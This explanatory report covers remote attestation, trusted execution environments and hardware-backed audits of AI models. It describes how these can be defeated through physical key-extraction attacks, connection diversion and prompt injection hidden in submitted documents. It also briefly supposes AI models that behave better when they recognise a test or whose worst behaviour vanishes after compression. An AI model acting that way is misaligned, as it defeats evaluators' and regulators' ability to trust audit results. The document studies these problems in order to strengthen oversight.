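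## How does a chip prove to an outsider what software a machine is running?

Suppose a regulator has examined and approved the program that turns a factory's smoke-sensor signal into daily readings. The program runs on the factory's own computer, where a one-line change could cut every reading by 10%. The regulator can't rely on the computer to report which program it is running, because a doctored program could give the approved program's name. Remote attestation instead uses a record that the program cannot rewrite, signed by a chip.

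### Digests, signatures and nonces

A digest is a fixed-length number that a hash function computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same digest. A regulator that has kept the digest of the approved program can therefore recognise that exact program later.

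A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Whoever holds the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the message came from that holder and has not changed since. The check does not reveal who the holder is, so somebody trustworthy has to vouch for whose key it is, usually in a signed certificate.

A signature stays valid after the facts have changed. If the factory's chip signed a truthful record on Monday, the factory could install a doctored program on Tuesday and keep sending Monday's record. To prevent this, the regulator first sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once, and the chip includes the nonce in what it signs. But as the IETF points out, a correct nonce shows only that the chip signed after the regulator chose the number. The facts in the record may be older, for example if the computer collected them when it started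 up three weeks earlier.

### Recording each program before it runs

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is usually a small chip with its own memory and keys, separate from the main processor. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, specifies it in *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019). The rest of the computer can interact with the TPM only through a fixed set of commands.

The TPM relies on other software to send it digests of what the computer runs, so the method depends on sending them in the right order. When the computer starts, it first runs a small piece of code that is hard to change, ideally stored in read-only memory. That code takes a digest of the next program, sends it to the TPM and only then starts the program, which does the same for the program after it. In the IETF's example, the first code records the bootloader, which loads the operating system, and the bootloader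 records the kernel, the operating system's core. The kernel can then record applications, such as the factory's readings program. Engineers call this "measured boot", because "measuring" is their word for taking a digest.

Measured boot does not stop a bad program from running. Under TCG's specification, a computer may enter any state, including an insecure one, as long as it reports that state accurately. The IAEA's metal seals similarly reveal tampering without preventing it.

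The TPM keeps the digests in registers. A typical TPM has 24 of them, according to TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, the documentation of an open-source firmware project. The first eight cover the firmware that starts the computer, and the next eight cover the operating system. Software cannot write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only send a digest, which the chip folds into the value already there:

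new = H(old ‖ digest)

H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two values end to end. The new value depends on every digest the register has received since the computer started, and on their order.

A toy version shows why a swapped component cannot be hidden afterwards. In it, digests have two digits, and H multiplies the old value by 7, adds the digest and keeps the last two digits. The bootloader's digest is 12, the approved kernel's is 35 and the readings program's is 58. The factory replaces the kernel with a doctored one whose digest is 36.

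| Component recorded | Register with the approved kernel | Register with the doctored kernel |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 00 | 00 |
| Bootloader (12) | 12 | 12 |
| Kernel (35 or 36) | 19 | 20 |
| Readings program (58) | 91 | 98 |

The regulator expects 91 and gets 98. The bootloader recorded the doctored kernel's digest, 36, before that kernel ran its first instruction. The kernel then controls the computer and can send the TPM any digest, but it cannot undo that entry. Sending the approved kernel's digest late would take the register from 20 to 75, which is still wrong. Restarting the computer clears the register, but the bootloader then records the doctored kernel's digest again.

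In the toy example, the doctored kernel could still avoid detection by calculating a made-up digest, 51, that takes the register from 20 straight to 91. A real hash function prevents this. With SHA-256, a common choice, the register has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and nobody knows a way to find the right digest that is much better than guessing.

From a value of 98, the regulator can tell that something has changed but not what, so the computer also keeps a log of each separate digest. The factory could edit the log, but the regulator can repeat the calculation from the logged digests and compare the result with the register. The unedited log of 12, 36 and 58 gives 98 and shows that the kernel changed. If the factory changes the 36 to 35, the result is 91, which does not match the register.

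TianoCore's rules keep anything that varies from one start to the next, such as the clock or the fan speed, out of the registers, because otherwise no two starts would produce the same values. Every legitimate update still changes a digest, so someone has to maintain the list of acceptable digests. TCG's specification also allows recording who signed each program, which takes less work. But the regulator would then accept anything that signer approves, and if the signer is the factory, the regulator is again taking the factory's word.

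### Signing the record

When the regulator asks for a report, the TPM signs the register values and the nonce with an attestation key. Engineers call the result a "quote". The factory's own software can also request signatures from the TPM, so the design has to prevent it from getting a forged quote signed. Every message the TPM generates about its own state begins with a special marker, and the TPM does not let the attestation key sign outside data that begins with that marker.

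The regulator also needs to know that the key belongs to a real TPM and not to a program imitating one. The manufacturer can certify a key unique to each chip, and other certificates can link the attestation key to that key. Another certificate can state that the TPM is properly connected to this particular computer. Without that certificate, the factory could connect a genuine TPM to a spare computer running approved software and send the regulator that TPM's quotes, while another computer produced the readings.

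No earlier program checks the first code that runs, and neither the chip nor that code can prove that it is itself trustworthy. TCG calls such components roots of trust, which "must be trusted because misbehavior is not detectable". Its newer attestation framework, TCG (2025), states that the part of a machine that collects facts cannot collect facts about itself. Someone outside has to vouch for a root of trust. According to a draft sequel, TCG (2026), that assurance ultimately depends on work no chip can do, such as design reviews, audits of the manufacturing process and physical security.

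### Which roles the factory may hold

The IETF's attestation architecture (RFC 9334) adds two roles to the attester, verifier and relying party. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the hardware, and a reference value provider supplies the digests that the verifier should expect. The IETF lets one organisation hold any combination of the five roles. This is sensible for general use, since a bank checking only its own laptops may reasonably do nearly everything itself. Certification calls for stricter limits because the certified party must not control the evidence.

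| Role | In the factory example | May the factory hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The computer and its TPM | Yes, if it cannot alter the recording or extract the key |
| Endorser | The TPM's manufacturer | No |
| Reference value provider | Whoever lists the approved digests | It may propose digests, but someone independent must confirm them |
| Verifier | The regulator's checking service | No |
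| Relying party | The people living downwind | Yes, but its own reliance assures nobody else |

The factory can own the attester, just as it can own a sealed meter, as long as it can't tamper with the device. The IETF notes that, in many uses, a device's owner must not be able to modify or extract its attestation keys, because anyone who could do so could forge evidence.

The IETF also describes owners who run their own endorser, so that their systems trust only devices on their own premises. This is good security for the owner, but in certification it would let the factory vouch for a fake TPM whose private key the factory holds.

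It is easy to overlook who supplies the reference values. If the factory wrote the readings program, it is the most convenient source of the program's digest. But if the verifier accepts that digest without independent confirmation, the factory can supply the digest of a doctored program and pass every check on genuine hardware. The TCG framework notes that reference values usually come from the device's manufacturer, which may not be the most trusted source, so verifiers typically have a policy naming the sources they accept.

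Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, finds the same problem in a proposed system for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. If the agency also maintains the list of approved models and scoring rules, it has a conflict of interest. Bicakci would prefer a regulator, a standards body or a group of institutions to keep the list. In the factory example, the regulator could itself compute the digest from the copy it examined. If it examined the source code, it would also have to confirm that the finished program came from that code.

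In the IETF's "passport" model, the verifier returns a signed result to the attester, here the factory, which shows it to relying parties as a traveller shows a passport. The factory cannot change the result, but it can withhold a failure or keep showing a pass after it has changed its software. An expiry date limits how long it can show an outdated pass. In the "background-check" model, the relying party receives the evidence, forwards it to the verifier and gets the result directly, so the factory never handles the result.

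### What a trusted execution environment adds

Measured boot records what a computer loaded, but the owner's administrators may still be able to get into the running system and change a program or its data in memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to keep them out. Hardware isolates one area of the machine, and the processor encrypts the memory there. Neither the operating system outside nor the hypervisor (the software that lets several virtual machines share one computer) can read it.

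Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, list versions from AMD, Intel, Arm and NVIDIA. Each can produce a report signed with a key built into the hardware. Bicakci describes three checks that an outsider makes on such a report:

- The signature must trace back to the chip maker's certificates.
- The digest of the code and settings loaded at the start must match the approved one.
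- The nonce must be fresh.

Isolation also leaves the outsider with less software to trust, because they no longer have to trust the computer's main operating system. That brings the design closer to Anderson's requirement that the protective mechanism be small enough to test completely, though it may still be far from meeting it, since some TEEs hold a whole virtual machine with its own operating system.

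A TEE's report can also include a small amount of data that the program inside supplies. If the readings program puts the digest of today's readings there, one signature covers both the program and its output. Anyone who receives the readings can compute their digest and compare it with the one in the report. If the factory has changed even one figure, the digests will differ.

Bicakci's proposed grant system uses this to show applicants that the agency used the model and scoring rules it announced, while hiding the details so that applicants can't write to please the model. The program inside the TEE creates a new signing key for each session, and the hardware's report certifies that key. The program then uses the key to sign a bundle containing the model's output and digests of the submitted file, the cleaned-up text that the model received, the model and the rules.

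An appeals board could use the bundle to confirm that nobody had substituted another model or raised a score afterwards, without seeing the model itself. But the agency cleans up the text outside the TEE. The board would have to repeat that step from the original file to make sure that the agency had not dropped a paragraph that mattered. The paper describes a design, and Bicakci does not report building it. (Other researchers have run AI benchmarks inside TEEs.)

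Spina and colleagues are more concerned about what happens after the first check. Most attestation today checks a TEE once, usually when it starts. A program that passes could later load unauthorised code or begin leaking data, and the original report would not show it. Their framework, a draft for public comment from the research organisation MITRE and two companies, calls for repeated checks of the hardware, the installed software and the behaviour of the running system. TCG notes that the time between checks determines how long an unexpected change can go undetected.

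The framework runs the checking program inside the TEE or right beside it. Only a signed verdict of pass, alert or fail leaves the machine. Sending out the raw evidence would expose private details and could mean exporting gigabytes of memory at every check. Outsiders who see only the verdict also need evidence that the right program produced it, as with the enrichment monitor's "go" or "no go".

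### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

A signed record is of no use once the factory has deleted it. Whoever keeps the list of approved digests could also add the doctored program after a complaint and claim that it had been there all along. Bicakci recommends putting both the signed records and the list in append-only logs, which accept new entries but reveal any change to old ones.

Such a log works rather like the TPM's register, but in public. The operator combines the digests of the entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single top digest covers the whole log. Outsiders save that digest. When the log grows, the operator has to prove that the new top digest still covers all the old entries in their original order, and the proof fails if the operator has altered or removed any of them. This paired structure, called a Merkle tree, keeps the proofs short. About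 20 digests are enough to show that a log of a million entries contains a particular record.

This protection depends on outsiders saving the top digests and comparing them with one another. Otherwise the operator could rewrite the whole log, or show one version to the regulator and another to the public. A log also preserves false entries just as it does true ones, and it lacks any record the factory never submitted.

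### Sokolov's experiment

In 2026, Sokolov tried the basic protocol as a way to check records about AI agents. An agent's software can keep a signed record of each action, who authorised it and its outcome. But if the operator has secretly switched to another model, the record may still look authorised, complete and correctly signed. Sokolov's protocol ties the record to a TPM quote by including a digest of the recorded outcome, together with a fresh nonce, in the signed data.

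The experiment simulated a startup that filled registers 0 to 3, with register 3 holding a digest that stood for the AI model. Sokolov then tested four situations:

- With the expected digests and a fresh nonce, the checking program accepted the quote.
- With a different digest in register 3, as if the operator had swapped the model, the signature was still valid but the registers no longer matched. The program marked the quote "contested".
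- When an old quote arrived in answer to a new nonce, the program rejected it as "expired".
- When a forged outcome arrived with the genuine quote from the first test, the check of the signed quote failed, because the quote was bound to the real outcome.

Swapping the model is the most useful of these tests, because only in that test could the agent's own record look entirely in order. The correctly signed quote is the evidence against the operator.

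The experiment shows that the protocol works, but not that any hardware is secure. The TPM was an emulator running as an ordinary program on a single workstation, so no physical barrier separated it from the owner. The "model" was a digest of a label, not of a model file, and the agent's record was made up for the test. The checking program did not examine manufacturer certificates, so it could not have told a genuine TPM from an imitation. Sokolov states these limits and proposes a study with real hardware and a real model as the next step. In practice, operators would also have to make their systems record the model file at startup, which not all do today.

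The protocol also does not prove that the model could have produced only the recorded outcome, although it does make it possible to detect whether someone later paired a different outcome with the quote. Language models often generate words partly at random, so an auditor who ran the same model on the same input might get a different answer. Sokolov suggests also recording the settings and the state of the random number generator. Even then, the auditor would need a matching set-up, because small differences in the order of calculations can change the result.

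### What a valid statement proves

If the signature, the nonce and the digests are all correct, the regulator has strong evidence that a machine with a genuine chip loaded the approved code. The strength of that evidence depends on the chip maker's keys and on how well the hardware resists attack.

A valid statement does not show that the code is safe or free of cheats. Volkswagen's cheat was part of the software it installed in the cars it sold. If those cars had carried attestation chips, and the regulator had approved the software's digest without finding the cheat, every car would have passed. Attestation extends an examination of one copy to every other machine that runs it, so it can be no better than that examination. Bicakci makes a similar point about grants, where a biased model or badly designed scoring rules would produce flawless bundles.

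Like a sealed tachograph, it also does not show that the inputs were true. In the grant system, an applicant might hide instructions to the model in white text on a white page. Bicakci's design includes a filter for such tricks, but it is not guaranteed to catch them all. If one got through, the appeals board would receive a valid, signed record of the approved model giving an undeserved score.

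## What would hardware-backed certification of an AI model look like?

An AI developer keeps its model's weights secret because they are expensive to produce and anyone who has them can run the model. An auditor keeps its test questions secret because a developer who has seen them could train the model to answer them. But a test requires the weights and the questions to be on the same computer. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, a Google DeepMind announcement (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), reports that either the auditor had to hand over its questions or the developer had to hand over its weights.

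Auditors have usually exposed their test questions to developers so that developers could keep their model weights private. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading developer's unencrypted weights to keep its questions private. They also cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half the 31 models they examined. Such leaks can be accidental. A developer may promise not to store the questions, but the auditor has no way to check.

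The public needs something else again. Someone who uses the model next month needs to know that it is the model the auditor tested.

### The Attestable Audits protocol

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) proposed meeting all these needs with TEEs, isolated areas of a processor that can prove to outsiders what software they loaded. The researchers assume that the developer and the auditor don't trust each other, and that neither trusts the company whose machines they rent. The auditor agrees on the test code and questions with a regulator beforehand, so the developer does not choose its own test.

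The protocol begins with an optional stage that compresses the model, because some TEEs are too small to hold a full-sized one. The TEE creates a new pair of encryption keys and issues a signed statement covering its software and its public key. The developer checks the statement, then encrypts the model so that only this TEE can decrypt it. The program inside the TEE compresses the model by storing each weight less precisely (quantisation). It then signs the digests of both versions and publishes those digests in an append-only log.

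This prevents a developer from training a small, well-behaved model for the audit and passing it off as a compressed copy of its product, as General Motors employees in India passed off specially tuned engines as ordinary ones. But the digests show only that one version came from the other, and the two may behave differently. Schnabl and colleagues would let a developer deploy the full model after an audit of the compressed one, which they treat as "a valid approximation". In principle, a developer could train a model whose worst behaviour disappears when it is compressed, so a cautious certifier would certify only the version it had tested.

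For the audit itself, a fresh TEE starts up with new keys. The developer sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions, each after checking the TEE's statement. The test runs in a sandbox, a closed-off area that stops malicious code in the model or the test from interfering with the rest of the program. Only an overall result comes out. The TEE publishes it in the log with a signed record that ties it to the digests of the model, the test code and the questions. (In the paper's pseudocode, the signed data include these digests but not the result, apparently by oversight. A working system would have to sign the result too, or someone could attach a different score.)

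That record is the closest thing the protocol has to a certificate. The developer can't invent a score without the TEE's signing key or alter one without invalidating the signature. It also can't train its next model on the questions, because it has never seen them.

Selecting results is harder to prevent. Singh and colleagues (2025), cited by Trask and colleagues, found that one leading developer had tested 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard and then published the best one's score. If all 27 had gone through Attestable Audits, the log would contain every result, but a customer who looked up the released model's digest would find only the best one. For the customer to find the other 26, the log would also have to show which developer submitted each model. Whoever runs the machine could also keep a bad result out of the log by interrupting the audit, which the protocol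 does not try to prevent. If the log recorded every audit that started, the missing result would at least be noticeable.

In the protocol's last stage, users query the model. Another TEE first collects the earlier records from the log and includes them in its own signed statement. When the developer loads the model, the program computes the model's digest and shuts down if it does not match the records. The user then sends an encrypted question and receives an answer with a signed record linking the model, its audit result, the question and the answer.

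This record prevents the developer from testing one model and selling another. A user who gets a dangerous answer can also take the record to a regulator as proof that the certified model produced the answer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that, after a self-driving car accident, the operator could similarly show a court that the car was running the audited software.

The protocol does not protect against a model that recognises a test and behaves better during it, because the records would still be genuine. It also does not determine who appoints and pays the auditor, so a developer could still look for one who asks easy questions.

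### A slow and expensive prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on TEEs rented from Amazon, using a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model with about eight billion weights. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), summarising documents and responding to toxic messages. For comparison, they ran the compressed model on ordinary processors and the uncompressed model on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most large AI models. They measured speed and cost in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.

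| Set-up | Model | MMLU accuracy | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, 4 processor cores | Compressed | 51.4% | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary machine, 4 cores | Compressed | 52.6% | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Ordinary machine, 8 cores | Compressed | 48.6% | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| Ordinary machine with a GPU | Uncompressed | 58.9% | 202 | $0.12 |

By these figures, the audit cost about 48 times as much in the TEE as on the GPU. The paper's text gives 21.7 times, but that matches the ratio for the ordinary four-core machine.

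Isolation accounted for little of the extra cost. The TEE was only about 10% slower than an ordinary machine with the same number of cores, although it needed a larger machine that cost twice as much to rent. Most of the rest of the extra cost came from running without a GPU, which Amazon's TEEs could not use.

The TEE doesn't seem to have made the model less accurate either. The compressed model scored about the same inside and outside it, and a gap of a few points on 500 questions can easily be chance. Some of the shortfall against the GPU came from answers in a format the scoring program could not read. Excluding those answers raises the TEE's score to 57.4%.

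### What protected GPUs cost in 2026

Schnabl and colleagues expected that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times. The overhead measured in 2026 is far lower. Recent Nvidia chips can extend a TEE from the main processor to the GPU and encrypt the data sent between them, which the industry calls confidential computing.

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested confidential inference on a single Nvidia H100 for Anonym, a Mozilla company. With protection on, a model with 7 billion weights slowed from 1,459 tokens per second to 1,239, a fall of 15%. A model with 30 billion weights slowed from 994 to 820, a fall of 17.5%. (The paper gives the gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides them by the slower speed.) Users also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first word of an answer. Wang and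 colleagues advise operators of similar systems to plan for 15–25% more capacity.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that confidential computing reduced performance on Nvidia's newer B200 chips by only about 1–3% with well-configured software, but the loss could reach 30–40% with standard settings. The GPU does arithmetic as fast as before, but each command it receives takes at least 12 microseconds longer. In one test, generating a piece of text took about 181 commands, and sending them one at a time made the step take 2.4 times as long. Bundling the commands together cut the slowdown to 4%. The loss was larger for training, about 10–13% on eight GPUs, because the chips constantly exchange encrypted data.

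Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if customers think protection adds little overhead. However, their paired runs used the same machine and differed only in the protection. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also reports a small overhead, under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion.

The slowdowns that Wang and colleagues measured would raise the GPU cost in the prototype's table from 12 cents to about 14 if protected GPUs rented for the same price as ordinary ones. Rental prices may differ, and none of these figures includes the auditor's time. Still, computing cost is no longer a good reason to refuse an attested audit of a model that fits on one machine.

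Hardware-backed certification is less certain to work for larger models. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described protected GPU computing as limited to one GPU at a time. Asad and Grunseid have since run it across eight GPUs, but only within a single machine. Trask and colleagues expect that auditing the largest models will require protected clusters of many machines, but have not yet built one for this purpose.

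### Google's pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that outside evaluators had tested one of its proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, without either side seeing the other's secrets. The model is small enough to run on a single H100. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested it with unpublished questions from the benchmark group MLCommons about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

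Two years earlier, in 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute had rehearsed the same approach with GPT-2, an old public model, and a few rows of a public dataset. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software for both trials, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 trial gave useful feedback but did not protect anything confidential.

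In the method Trask and colleagues describe, each side asks the TEE for a signed statement of what software it is running before sending anything. Each side must also approve the other's code before it runs. If the code is a trade secret, the developer may black out parts of it, provided a checking program confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. None of those functions can send data out of the TEE, so the hidden code should have no way to leak the auditor's questions.

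The pilot fell short of this design. The evaluators could not inspect all of Google's software, and the checking program could not cover all of it, because the software contained proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace. The source code of the operating system inside the TEE is open, but the build process uses private signing keys, so outsiders could not rebuild the system and get the same digest. They could only compare the digest with one that Google publishes.

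Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, so Google was the developer under test, the owner of the cloud and the verifier. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the set-up, which seems reasonable for a first trial whose main purpose was to keep secrets. The same set-up would be too weak for certification, where the developer should not also be the verifier. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, acknowledge these problems and plan to return to them.

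The evaluators could check considerably more than in an ordinary test through Google's public interface, where Google can read every question. The public gained much less, because the technical report gives no safety scores and people who use Gemini have no proof that they are getting the copy the evaluators tested. The pilot covered something like the audit stage of Attestable Audits, but not the stage for users.

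Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, not computing cost. Standard contracts and reusable, pre-approved software would probably help more than faster chips.

### Attested services for customers

Several large companies have developed AI services that rely on attestation, mainly to keep customers' data private. Bicakci describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in a TEE and publishes a policy naming the approved versions of the model, its supporting software and its standing instructions. Customers can verify that the service matches the policy, but if Microsoft writes the policy, they learn only that Microsoft is running what it listed.

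Apple's Private Cloud Compute also lets outsiders inspect the software environment. Schnabl and colleagues compare this to their plan to publish everything needed to rebuild the audit's environment. Anthropic has published a technical approach to confidential inference with privacy guarantees for users' prompts. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced in September that Google's service could protect a user's stored data across devices.

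Stored memory is convenient for customers but makes certification harder. Attestable Audits gives each user a fresh TEE with nothing left over from earlier conversations. But if a service remembers its users, its answers may depend on personal data the auditor never saw. The audited and deployed systems can then behave differently even when their weights are identical.

Privacy services already provide much of what certification needs, since they let a customer's device check what software is running before it sends a question. Certification would also require an independent auditor to publish a result for the exact digest of that software, and the customer's device to look up that result.

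### Meters that count operations

Some rules concern how a developer made a model rather than how it behaves. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The government had to rely on the developers' own count.

A secure meter would count operations inside the chip and sign the total, much as an electricity meter records a household's consumption. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists such meters among the components that future AI chips might need, along with tamper-proofing, reliable clocks and counters that can only go up. Otherwise, the chip's owner could turn the counter back and erase a month of training from the record.

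Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that each perform an average of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Together they would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days. A regulator could add up the signed totals from the chips. But if the developer handed over readings from only 6,000 chips, the sum would be 40% too low even though every reading was genuine. To detect the missing chips, the regulator would need an independent list of them all.

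*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the policy institute RAND, suggests another check, using sensors outside the chips to measure how much electricity a data centre uses. Inspectors would estimate how much computing that electricity could support and compare that estimate with what the owner declared. They would still have to look for data centres that the owner had not declared.

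A count of operations alone doesn't distinguish training from answering customers' questions, so the meter would also have to link its count to a particular job. Developers sometimes repeat calculations to save memory or recover from a failure, and a rule would have to state whether to include the repeats. Even a perfect count is only indirect evidence about safety. Baker and colleagues point out that someone must separately show that a limit on operations addresses the danger that worries policymakers.

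Secure meters are still at the research stage. O'Gara and colleagues, whose work came out of a 2024 workshop, say that the meters and other mechanisms might have to withstand tampering by governments. Owners will also want assurance that a device inside their chips is not reporting more than it should.

### Mathematical proof instead of a chip's signature

All these methods require outsiders to trust a chip maker. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid that. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, runs the model, and produces a mathematical proof that the answer came from those weights. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or rerunning the model. The developer could not alter an answer or switch to another model, even with full control of its own hardware.

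Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model. Schnabl and colleagues describe the method as orders of magnitude slower than a TEE. Bicakci calls it computationally prohibitive, as of April 2026, for language models with tens of billions of weights. The amount of computation varies so much with the model's design and the length of the text that a single figure would mean little. Proofs for small models are already possible, so a certifier could perhaps use them for a simple program such as a scoring formula.

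A zero-knowledge proof also solves only half of the auditor's problem. Producing the proof requires running the model on the questions, so a developer that produced it would see them. To hide the questions as well, the developer would have to compute on encrypted data, which Bicakci describes as several orders of magnitude too slow for practical use with models of this type.

### Re-running a sample

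Repeating some of the work takes much less computation. In Gujarat, independent engineers re-measured a random fifth of the auditors' readings, and a verifier could do something similar with a model's answers. The developer would first file digests of its questions, answers and settings, so that it couldn't change them later. The verifier would then pick some of the questions at random, run the certified model on them and compare the answers.

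If the developer secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of its answers, a random sample of 300 answers would include at least one from that model 95% of the time. Re-running 300 answers of 500 tokens each would cost about 18 cents at the GPU price in the prototype's table, and perhaps a few dollars for a much larger model. To be equally sure of catching a swap that affected one answer in 10,000, the verifier would need about 30,000 answers, which is still affordable.

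The verifier therefore needs little computing power, but it does need the weights and a computer that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that the two sides could guard together. This still relies on hardware, but a few machines in a locked room are easier to inspect than a whole data centre. The verifier must also allow for small differences between runs of the same model. If the allowance is too large, a closely related model might pass as the certified one.

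The same idea could apply to training. A developer would save copies of the model as training progressed, and a verifier would repeat the steps between some of them. Repeating 1% of a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 100 of the chips in the earlier example about 290 days, so sampling a large training run is expensive. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem of detecting code or data designed to deceive this kind of check.

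Re-running checks only the work the developer declared, so a developer could leave its worst answers out of the filed records. Users could catch some omissions by comparing their own conversations with the filed digests. To detect undeclared training, Baker and colleagues would combine re-runs with power measurements, interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers. They expect cheaters could evade the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress, while interviews and whistleblower programmes need little new technology.

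## How can the hardware guarantee fail, and who then controls the evidence?

Anyone who relies on a chip's signed statement assumes that nobody has stolen or misused the chip's keys, that the chip maker vouches only for genuine chips, and that the statement covers everything the certificate is about. Ghanem and Al-Bander give records from protected hardware their top score of 3, but acknowledge that the score depends on an uncompromised root of trust. If one of these assumptions is wrong, the signature still looks valid, so the verifier gets no warning.

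### When the certified party owns the machine

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment forged valid attestations from fully updated machines in 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reported no known use of the attack outside the laboratory. But the attack also undermines the protected GPUs that AI audits would need, because Nvidia's system relies on a TEE in the main processor. Someone with the stolen keys could run an AI model with no protection while appearing to protect it, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

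In September 2026, a different team forged Intel attestations with parts costing $159, excluding labour (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, *DDRop*, 2026). The attacker needs physical access to the machine only once, briefly, and can do the rest in software. In one demonstration, a machine running software of the attacker's choice passed remote attestation as if it were running the approved program, which is what a certified party that wanted to cheat would need.

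Chip makers do not promise that their products will resist such attacks. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no remedy for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for its product. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and Arm took it on an earlier attack, according to another article in The Hacker News (2025).

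The makers' position seems not to have changed in 2026. In June, *πCreds* (2026), a proposal for credentials that rely on TEEs, still described physical attacks as outside the makers' threat models, and added that stealing the signing key "completely invalidates attestation guarantees". In September, *TEE Anchor* (2026) said that a real fix requires new processor hardware and that waiting for it is unrealistic. Intel once sold a consumer TEE that resisted this kind of attack, but discontinued it partly because the protection slowed it down.

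AMD has sometimes done more than it promised. In December 2025, it released fixes for a different physical attack, although its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* puts that attack outside the threat model too. In November 2026, it announced tamper-resistant chips, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, but these belong to its Versal line for devices outside the data centre. Makers do fix flaws that attackers can exploit without physical access. For example, AMD has released fixes for a flaw, described by Tom's Hardware in April 2026, that let a dishonest cloud company forge AMD attestations.

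The makers' position is easier to defend for cloud privacy than for certification. A hospital that rents a protected machine worries mainly about hackers, other customers on the same machine and administrators who might look at its files. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026) lists similar adversaries, including a malicious insider at the cloud company. The company itself gains little by breaking into its own servers to read one hospital's records, and could lose its business if anyone found out.

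In certification, the party with physical access to the computer may also have a reason to forge the evidence. A factory that owns the computer can work on it undisturbed for weeks and buy an identical one to practise on. Tolk and Zendel assumed the same of countries that host nuclear inspectors. If the regulator accepts reports from any genuine chip, the factory may only need to make one of its own chips sign false statements.

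### Putting the machine in someone else's hands

One reply is to have a third party hold the machine. Schnabl and colleagues rented their TEEs from Amazon, so a developer doing the same would need help from Amazon's staff to reach the hardware. That makes access much harder than if the machine were in the developer's own server room. But a technician might take a bribe, and a cloud company may want to keep a large customer happy, much as the auditors in Gujarat did. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention tampering in transit and access compelled by a government.

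The verifier has to know that the third party holds the machine, which an ordinary attestation doesn't show. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025) points out that users implicitly trust the cloud provider, yet the attestation doesn't tie the report to that provider. A report from a guarded data centre can therefore look the same as one from the developer's basement. The paper calls for hardware makers to include physical access in the threat model, and suggests that existing identifiers for each physical machine could help in the meantime. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) addresses the same gap by seeking assurance that a protected machine runs in a data centre, while *TEE Anchor* would have an organisation endorse the machine.

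Customers of an attested service can also be misled about which machine they are connected to. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues tested seven ways of tying an attestation to the connection it is supposed to protect. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), none of them stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine after the customer had checked a legitimate one. A user could therefore verify the certified model and then get answers from a different one. The affected services included Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp.

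Third-party custody is also awkward when the developer owns the cloud. In Google DeepMind's pilot, the evaluators' test questions sat on Google's own servers, so their secrecy depended partly on Google not attacking its own hardware. If the server were in the auditor's office instead, the auditor could try to copy the model's weights. A room that both sides guard, like the small clusters Baker and colleagues propose, would suit an audit that fits on one machine. Guarding every server that answers customers' questions would be far more expensive.

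### Using several makers' chips, and cancelling stolen keys

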